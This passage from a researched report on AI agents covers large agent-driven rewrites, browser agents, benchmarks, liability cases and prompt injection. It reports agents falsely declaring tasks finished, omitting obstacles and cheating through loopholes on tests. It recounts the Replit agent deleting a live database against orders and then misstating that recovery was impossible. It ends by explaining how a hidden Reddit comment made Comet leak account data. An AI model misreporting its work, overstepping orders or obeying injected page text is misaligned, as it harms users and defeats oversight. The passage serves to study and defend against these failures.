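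The last constraint is review before merging, when someone decides whether the agent's changes join the main code. AI now does part of this review. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub estimates that its cheapest review, in which four AI reviewers vote, catches 57% of issues for a median of $0.19. Its most thorough review uses eight reviewers across three models, plus another to check their findings, and catches 67% for $7.90. That still leaves a third of the issues for a person, a test or a user to find. Voting also discards some real bugs that only one reviewer spotted.

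A better harness can still make a noticeable difference. Microsoft moved its Copilot assistant in another editor, Visual Studio, to the newer harness and kept the same models. Endicott reports in *Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Visual Studio to reduce AI coding mistakes* that the assistant then solved 124 of 157 coding tasks, up from 103. Liu and Han found much smaller differences on average, but they compared three current harnesses, while Microsoft compared a new one with the one it was replacing.

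### Three large jobs

During 2026, developers used agents for work that would previously have taken teams of people years. Three cases come with enough detail to compare.

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust | Translate a program from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust | Write a proof that a computer can check |
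| Time | 11 days | 14.5 weeks | 28.7 hours |
| Model use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | About 2 billion output tokens |
| Supervision | One engineer, watching most of the time | One engineer, with teammates reviewing | None, apart from automatic reminders |
| Main check | More than a million test assertions | Automated tests and regular releases | The proof checker Lean |

Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to rewrite it in Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

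Before starting the rewrite, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and had agents record how long each piece of data must stay in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows because Sumner thinks a model that has just written some code is biased towards accepting it. In one example he gives, the reviewer saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

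The first full run went wrong in about two minutes. Agents sharing a folder used version-control commands that set aside or erased one another's work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code, 16 to each. Later, some of Bun's tests used so much memory or started so many processes that the job needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide, so he made the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

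When agents made the same mistake repeatedly, Sumner changed the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, some agents had been writing dubious workarounds with long comments justifying them. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. He merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

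Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the code inside an assertion always runs, but Rust removes the kind of assertion the agents used from release builds, along with the code inside it. By July, Willison (2026) had found a preview of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

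GitHub took a slower route when it rewrote the Copilot runtime, the program that runs Copilot's agents, in Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026), the engineer in charge, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub estimates he spent about three weeks on the job and thinks it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the migration took 128 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review). Toub replaced one component at a time in the live code, and GitHub shipped 135 releases along the way. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old parts to the new, but it allowed GitHub to find problems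 in one component before moving on to the next.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, since teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use it. But he notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

### A thousand agents and a theorem

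Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had the freest agents of the three. The company had already produced one computer-checked proof in September 2026, using Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of mathematics, and dozens of agents directed by a researcher. Early attempts at that proof had failed because the agents lost track of what was finished. Prove2Me fixed this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. The job took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens.

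*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed both the platform and the researcher for the second attempt. The company gave 1,000 agents general programming tools and a shared database, and made one agent the lead and the rest helpers. It didn't tell them how to organise themselves, and its only guidance on proving the theorem was a one-sentence sketch of the standard route. The agents used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

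According to a Russian account, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead agent spent the first ten minutes creating five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It initially spread the agents evenly across the statements. After about half an hour, it postponed 47 statements that the helpers thought were too hard for the time available and moved almost all the agents to ten easier ones. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing the hardest part at below 1%. When little else remained, about 750 helpers divided that part into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it.

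The remaining limits applied to how the agents used their computers, not to the mathematics. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit in advance, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The separate sandboxes also kept the run going. When agents had shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

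This is good evidence that agents can organise a huge job themselves, but the two attempts aren't a controlled comparison. The second team had a newer model, 47 results proved in the first attempt, and a list of 59 milestones towards the theorem, which meant someone had already done part of the planning. Martin calls it a "toy experiment".

### What made these jobs checkable

A program that already works is an unusually complete specification. *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* (Danjou), which describes moving a smaller tool to Rust with AI, distinguishes a port from a rewrite. A port keeps the same behaviour, edge cases and tests, so nobody has to make the design decisions again. Bun had a further advantage because its tests are written in TypeScript and could run on both the old and new versions. Lean gives an even stronger check, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows,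 but people still have to check that the statement being proved is the one they meant.

Ordinary tests can leave large gaps, as Anthropic found when it rewrote its API, the service through which other programs use its models. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but checking it took months. By April, about 98% of the tests passed, but only about a quarter of the inputs matched when the team compared the old and new programs on real traffic, according to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*. The team also found more than 100 assertions that had become weaker when the tests moved to the new language. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, the engineers ran the model once and fed its output through both programs. Agents then proposed corrections from inside a sandbox, and people reviewed them.

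Bun's tests didn't have to be translated, so they couldn't be weakened in translation. But tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to write down, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a model translate Codex's command-line program from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python, and guided the work with public agent benchmarks, which are a looser check. A good score shows that the new agent can solve the benchmark's problems, but not that it behaves like the old one elsewhere.

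### Does fixed structure become a burden?

Some builders now argue that hand-built structure holds better models back. A fixed step usually makes up for a weakness in a particular model. When a later model lacks that weakness, the step still takes extra time and money, and it can rule out a better method. SWE-agent's special commands helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal, but a year later mini-SWE-agent did far better without them. The agents that proved Fermat's theorem did so without using Prove2Me. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says developers may need to change instructions written for earlier models. It also gives advice for when the model stops before the work is done, so developers can't remove everything.

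Others defend workflows as more predictable, easier to audit and cheaper. The Decoder reports that ordinary automation now surrounds and steers agents, mainly because they aren't predictable enough alone. An organisation can also inspect a fixed procedure before it runs, while an agent's log records only what has already happened. Anthropic recommends having Fable 5 plan the work and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carry it out. This gave 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost on a web-research test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. But that saving comes from dividing the work between two models, and the planner still chooses the steps.

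The evidence mostly favours letting agents choose their own steps when feedback is fast and clear. An agent can use a failed test or a rejected proof to see what to fix, and a wrong turn wastes only time and tokens. Yet the large projects kept some structure, and all three jobs kept their checks. The agents working on Fermat's theorem built a tracking system that served much the same purpose as Prove2Me's graph, and Sumner set a fixed order of writing, reviewing and correcting for the whole of Bun. A loop like Sumner's may remain useful with better models, because its purpose is to catch errors rather than to specify how the model should translate.

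The case for giving agents freedom is weaker when a project needs new design decisions. Over about six days, agents at the coding company Cursor wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code. It could display Google's home page, though existing components did some of the work. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a maintainer of Servo, an open-source browser engine the project drew on, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said that people need to be involved at every level. The agents could check whether the code compiled and a page appeared, but neither result shows whether anyone can maintain the design.

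New designs can succeed when people make the main decisions. Seven people at Anthropic used AI tools to build Scion, a system for storing the company's code, and moved the whole company to it in five months. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* compares this with a Google project that took a larger team more than four years, though the Google project faced greater difficulties. Old software can be as hard to judge as new designs without a complete set of tests. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code. In response, van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of many millions of lines within months.

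The shop's refunds have the slowest feedback of these examples. If an agent misreads the policy and refuses a refund, the shop finds out only if the customer complains. A better model would probably handle the replacement kettle correctly more often than the workflow did, but people would have to check a sample of its decisions for the shop to learn how often. Until then, the shop has good reason to keep the policy check and the payment in ordinary code.

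## What goes wrong when an agent uses a browser on someone's behalf?

A coding agent can often learn from a failed test that it has broken something, but a browser agent usually has only the next web page to go on. It also works inside the user's accounts, so it can mistakenly place real orders, send emails or delete things in the user's name. The best agents of 2026 complete nearly three-quarters of the tasks in a demanding test of computer use. But when researchers made websites misbehave in realistic ways, more than half of the runs that agents reported as finished had failed.

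### From page to click

A harness can show a model a web page in three forms. A screenshot is a picture of what a person would see. The page code, or DOM (document object model), is the structured text the browser uses to draw the page. The accessibility tree is a shorter version of that structure, which browsers build for software that reads pages aloud to blind users. On a page selling a kettle, the tree might contain a heading, the text "£40" and a button called "Add to basket", but nothing about colours or layout.

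Suppose a user asks an agent to order that kettle. If the model gets a screenshot, it replies with an action and a position, such as a click 840 pixels from the left and 510 from the top. If it gets text, the harness numbers the buttons and boxes, and the model replies with something like "click 27". The harness performs the click, waits for the page to change and sends the model the new page. Typing and scrolling work the same way. This is the ReAct loop with a browser as the tool, and one order may take fifteen rounds.

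A screenshot shows only the part of the page on screen, and an agent working from one can hit the wrong button if its click is a few pixels off. The page's code can run to many thousands of words, and it doesn't contain text that appears only inside an image.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on copies of seven consumer websites, giving each model page code in some runs and screenshots in others. The models did far better with page code. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 72% of tasks with code and 28% with screenshots. Two of the three screenshot agents failed mainly by repeating the same action without making progress. The harness also differed between the two kinds of input, so the input may not explain the whole gap.

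A browser agent can act on a user's accounts because it uses the user's login. When a user signs in to a shop, the browser stores a session cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with every request to identify the account. The shop's server can't easily tell whether a person or a program clicked, so an agent in that browser can pay with the saved card, change the delivery address or read old orders. The builder of the refund workflow could keep the payment tool away from the model, but most websites have no login that allows browsing without buying.

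### From computer use to Dots and Muse

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use" for developers, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received screenshots of a computer and sent back mouse and keyboard actions. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, offered much the same to paying consumers. It ran a browser on OpenAI's servers, and users took over the controls to log in.

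Perplexity's Comet (July 2025) and OpenAI's Atlas (October 2025) put the agent into the user's own browser, where the user was often logged in. A US appeals court described how Comet works in a ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). When someone asks Comet's assistant to find an item on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's computer carries them out.

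In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, and Meta launched one called Muse. Dots can browse, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Many products still avoid the riskiest step, completing a purchase. *Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026), written for Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, scored the documentation of 45 browsing tools from 0 to 2 on each of ten capabilities. Completing a purchase had the lowest average, 0.43. Only six tools had full documentation for it, and only two of those, from Amazon and OpenAI, were also documented as asking the user first. These scores reflect what vendors are willing to promise, and a product may have features that its documentation omits.

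### How often do they succeed?

The first results were poor. OSWorld, a benchmark released in April 2024, tested agents on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and browsers. The best agent completed 12% of them, compared with 72% for people. On WebArena, the best agent of 2023 had completed 14%. Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 15% on OSWorld using only screenshots. Three months after its release, the model behind Operator scored 38% on OSWorld and 58% on WebArena.

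In 2026 the leading labs report results on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the best yet at using computers and browsers. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut the time per task from about 75 minutes to about 40 in a simulation of real delays. According to InfoQ (2026), Astra can fill in forms, update customer records and install software through the same windows and buttons that people use. The two versions of the test aren't directly comparable, so although Astra's score matches what people scored on the original OSWorld, it doesn't mean that agents have reached human level.

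Results on live websites have needed more correction. Agents scored well in early 2025 on WebVoyager, a popular test with 643 tasks, and Operator reached 87%. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi et al., April 2025) tested agents on 300 realistic tasks across 136 live websites and had people judge the results. Operator completed 61% of the tasks. Apart from Operator and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024 that completed about 31%.

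The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later ran the same 300 tasks with other models and harnesses. GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171 for the whole test. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, about nine times as much.

Some of the earlier scores were too high because of how the tests judged success. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) re-ran WebVoyager's tasks offline, where nothing on the sites could change, and five models scored 12.8 to 33.1 points below the figures their developers had reported from live sites. The conditions differed in several ways, but one problem was that a judge that sees only screenshots can pass an attempt even when the site's database shows that the basket is empty or that no booking was submitted. Training a model with such a judge rewards it for appearing to finish a task, even when it hasn't.

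Tests also wrongly record some attempts as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked a sample of recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were scored incorrectly, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. Most of these were valid solutions that the checking program didn't recognise. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

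ShellBench, from November 2026, is the closest test of the kind of work people give to Dots and Muse. Agents must complete multi-step personal tasks using emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The researchers didn't test the consumer products, which may perform better or worse because of their own software.

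### Finished, or only declared finished

A browser agent normally ends its run by signaling that the task is complete, often with a positive summary. Users need to know how often that signal is wrong.

Hale (2026) reports in the September TechRadar article *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents fall short of what they claim to do. The claims in the Decodo study it is based on came from vendors' documents, not from agents reporting on their own work, so the study offers some evidence about advertising but doesn't measure false reports of completion. Decodo also tried some tools by hand. Devin finished 2 of 10 tasks, and a browser called Fellou got stuck on complicated pages and couldn't get past CAPTCHAs.

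Yin and colleagues did measure them with BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks. Each agent attempts every task twice, first on a working website and then with one added fault that a competent person could work around, such as a temporary server error, a decoy record or a "Saved" message when the site has saved nothing. A program then checks the site's database, so neither the agent's own report nor the look of the page affects the score.

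| Tasks completed | Working site | Site with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| People, first attempt (140 of the tasks) | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page code | 72% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, page code | 61% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, page code | 55% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10% | 6% |

On the faulty sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that the six page-code agents declared finished had failed. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs finished, while the other four declared nearly all of theirs finished. Declaring fewer runs finished didn't make the two Claude models more accurate, as those declarations were still wrong 55% and 58% of the time.

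In one task, the agent had to return an item on a copy of Amazon's site. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received a forged success message and declared the run finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. It completed the same task when the site worked properly. Such faults are the harshest in the test because the page gives the agent false information, and 70% of runs with them failed. But they account for less than a fifth of the page-code agents' failures, so forged messages aren't the main reason for the high failure rates.

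Giving these agents more steps would probably not help, since they stop on their own. Yin and colleagues suggest having them re-read the site's state before they finish. For the return, that would mean opening the order page and checking that a return appears there. Some of the researchers work for Amazon, which sells its own agent and is fighting other companies' shopping agents in court, but scoring with a database check leaves little room for bias. The models tested predate autumn 2026, and newer ones may check their work more often.

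Agents can also be wrong about their own work without misleading messages. *WebPageBench* (2026) compares agents' completion signals with records of what happened on the page. In three sets of runs with the browser-use harness, agents signalled completion on at least 99% of tasks but had completed between 70% and 79%. With another harness, a GPT-5.6 model signalled completion every time and was right 59% of the time, so its signal could not be used to tell completed tasks from failed ones.

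Some agents complete a task but fail to report that they did. When a Gemini model ran in a harness called OpenHands, 18 of its 87 verified successes ended without a completion signal. A user who gets no confirmation of an order may place it again.

False reports are common in coding too, where agents have tests to rely on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in agents' final reports and finds that 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a new branch in the main repository and wrote "Done". Every step had worked, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch somewhere else, so the person who asked for the change didn't have it.

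### The eggs and the database

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could get delivered. Operator found some through the grocery service Instacart, where Fowler had an account and a saved card, and bought them for $31.43, including delivery and fees. No attacker had tricked it into buying them. Fowler had asked only for a search, and OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase.

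In a more serious case five months later, a coding agent from the company Replit erased a live database after being told to make no more changes without permission. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agents use for development from those that serve real users.

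Both agents went beyond what the user had asked, but Lemkin had also given an explicit order to stop. That order was only text in the agent's context, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The false statement about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.

An agent can also overreach in ways too small for the user to notice. One BreakingWeb task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks those five and one other message completes the task but also makes a change the user didn't want. Such actions caused 18% of the page-code agents' failures but almost none of the screenshot agents' failures, because the screenshot agents seldom finished the task.

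It's hard to say how often such things happen outside tests. The security company Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12% named the exact model and version. We can't calculate a rate from the list, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many incidents went unreported.

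### Cheating, omission and overreach in current models

Controlled tests can give rates, but each test counts something different. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of "reward hacking", or using a loophole to get a good score, such as looking up the answers, instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rates, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the highest.

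The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had released a similar test called CheatBench in October. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* says the team first noticed the problem on freelance jobs, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. OpenAI based its own test for overreach on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised goal.

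| Test | What it counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Scoring through a loophole instead of doing the task | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench | Shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| OpenAI's overreach test, two models | Going beyond the authorised goal | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

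The first two tests both found very large differences between models, but they measured different cheating rates for the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and 11% of CheatBench's. The next-lowest rate on CheatBench was 39%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These rates depend heavily on how tempting the loopholes are. OpenAI's 0% comes from a test that the company designed after a known failure and that ran without the safeguards of the released products.

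Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities to cheat has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if the opportunities are independent. Gray Swan makes the same point in arguing that the target rate should be very close to zero.

Asking an agent afterwards isn't a dependable way to find out whether it overstepped its task or broke a rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that when the institute asked them about it, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The institute counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another model to search the records of each run, and treats its counts as lower limits because that model can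 miss cases.

An agent can also mislead its user by leaving something out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which covers how models report obstacles that stopped them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, said the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* gives the example of a user asking the model to edit a file that is missing. Extra instructions in Codex reduced the omissions.

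GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list but is worse than its predecessor at mentioning some problems, so a low score for one kind of dishonesty isn't good evidence about another. For someone who sends an agent shopping, omissions may matter more than cheating. If the agent orders only two of three items because the third is out of stock, the user needs to know.

Unlike these tests, ShellBench covers ordinary errands, and it counts broken safety requirements regardless of the agent's intent. Agents broke at least one requirement in 15.7% of all attempts, and in about a tenth of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. On one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of attempts, and on another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. These failures look more like oversights than cheating, and on a few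 tasks a large share of them may come from traps set by the designers.

### Who bears the loss?

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that could only answer questions. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay him the reduction.

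In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

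The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply to any business that lets an agent deal with its customers. If the shop's refund agent made up a rule and promised a customer £35, the shop would have trouble arguing that the agent, not the shop, was responsible for the promise.

A browser agent works for the customer rather than the business. When Operator bought the eggs, the grocer had received a valid order from a logged-in customer and had done nothing wrong. The loss falls first on the user, who can try to return the goods, dispute the payment or claim against the company that made the agent. *Moffatt* helps little with such a claim, because it concerned what a business had told its own customer. It suggests that a company can't avoid liability by blaming its software, but whether an agent's maker owes the user for a bad purchase depends on the contract between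 them and on consumer law, neither of which the tribunal had to consider.

### Whose consent does an agent need?

A shopping site may object to an agent's actions even when the user has agreed to them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' private accounts through its Comet browser and ignoring requests to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs". In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site.

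Amazon's main argument relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The argument had a strong precedent in a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may shut out a third party even when users have willingly given that party their passwords, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. On that reasoning, Amazon's refusal would outweigh its customers' consent.

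The new case depended on who was using Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, one judge at the appeal hearing suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key and that Perplexity then goes in. Another asked whether an AI agent can have intent. On 4 August 2026 the court decided that the user is the person who accesses the site. It reasoned that the statute applies to persons and that Comet's assistant, however advanced, is a tool (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity therefore probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, and the court lifted the ban. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent.

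The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may enter websites for their users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left it in place on 10 September after a further challenge from Amazon. But the ruling covers only one meaning of "access" on the facts then before the court, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

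That footnote could move the risk to users, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, they may also be the ones breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. In his view, if websites can forbid agents by contract, people may break the law without realising it, but a site that has clearly refused agents has some claim to legal support.

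Amazon has since relied more on contract terms and on blocking. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, and users who sent the agent to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated terms they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's refusal. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Both claims can be true, because a system can store a password without showing it to the model.

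The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because the appeals court had reasoned that users reached Amazon through their own computers. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law. For now, a customer's permission probably keeps Comet from violating the hacking statute, at least when it runs as the appeals court described, but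 it doesn't oblige Amazon to give the agent access.

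## How can a web page turn an agent against its user?

A stranger can put instructions for an agent in a web page, email or shared document, and the agent may do harm by following them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In Anthropic's first tests of its browser agent, in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards. In 2026, stronger attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against its Claude 5 models with every safeguard on. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both said in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely.

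### One stream of text

The harness puts a page's text in the same context window as the user's request, and the model predicts its next words from all of it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-reviewed kettle, and one review contains an instruction for AI agents to open the user's email. The harness can mark the reviews as untrusted, but that mark is also just text, so the model still has to infer from wording and position that the instruction isn't part of its task, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

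Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers know how to fix it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written program runs them. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a program can prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's data, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, he points out, because it handles both instructions and data as tokens. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker doesn't have.

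An injection often only makes a chatbot give a bad answer, such as recommending a job applicant who hid instructions in a CV, but it can make an agent take actions. Anthropic says browsers increase the risk because any page, advertisement or embedded document could carry an attack, and because the agent can respond in many ways, such as filling in forms and downloading files. David C advises builders to assume that a successful attacker can use every tool the agent has. In a logged-in browser, those tools could reach the user's email, shopping accounts and stored files.

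### Why keeping websites apart doesn't help

A browser's same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading or changing pages on another. If someone has their bank and a scam site open, the scam site can't read their balance. But the user can read both sites, and the user's agent may be able to as well. An injected instruction can make the agent read something on one site and type it into another. To the browser, this is much like a user copying and pasting.

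Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents. Four (Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) read material that a page had embedded from a different site. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not, though Edge's agent freely read other open tabs. The researchers also showed that in Atlas, one site could use the agent to steal data from another. They conclude that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

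OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The study indeed lacked one, since it set out to learn what a successful injection could do, not how easily one succeeds. Others have found the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks on several agentic browsers, including some that leak data between sites, and compares them to attacks that web developers spent years learning to prevent. According to Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine*, a June 2026 benchmark found that agentic browsers often broke the separation between sites even when not under attack.

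### The Comet disclosure

The best-known demonstration came from Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described a user who opened a Reddit discussion in Comet and asked the assistant to summarise the page. One comment contained hidden instructions. Comet passed the page's text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, and the assistant followed the instructions. With no further action from the user, it opened their Perplexity account page and their Gmail, where they were already logged in, and sent out enough information for an attacker to take over the Perplexity account.

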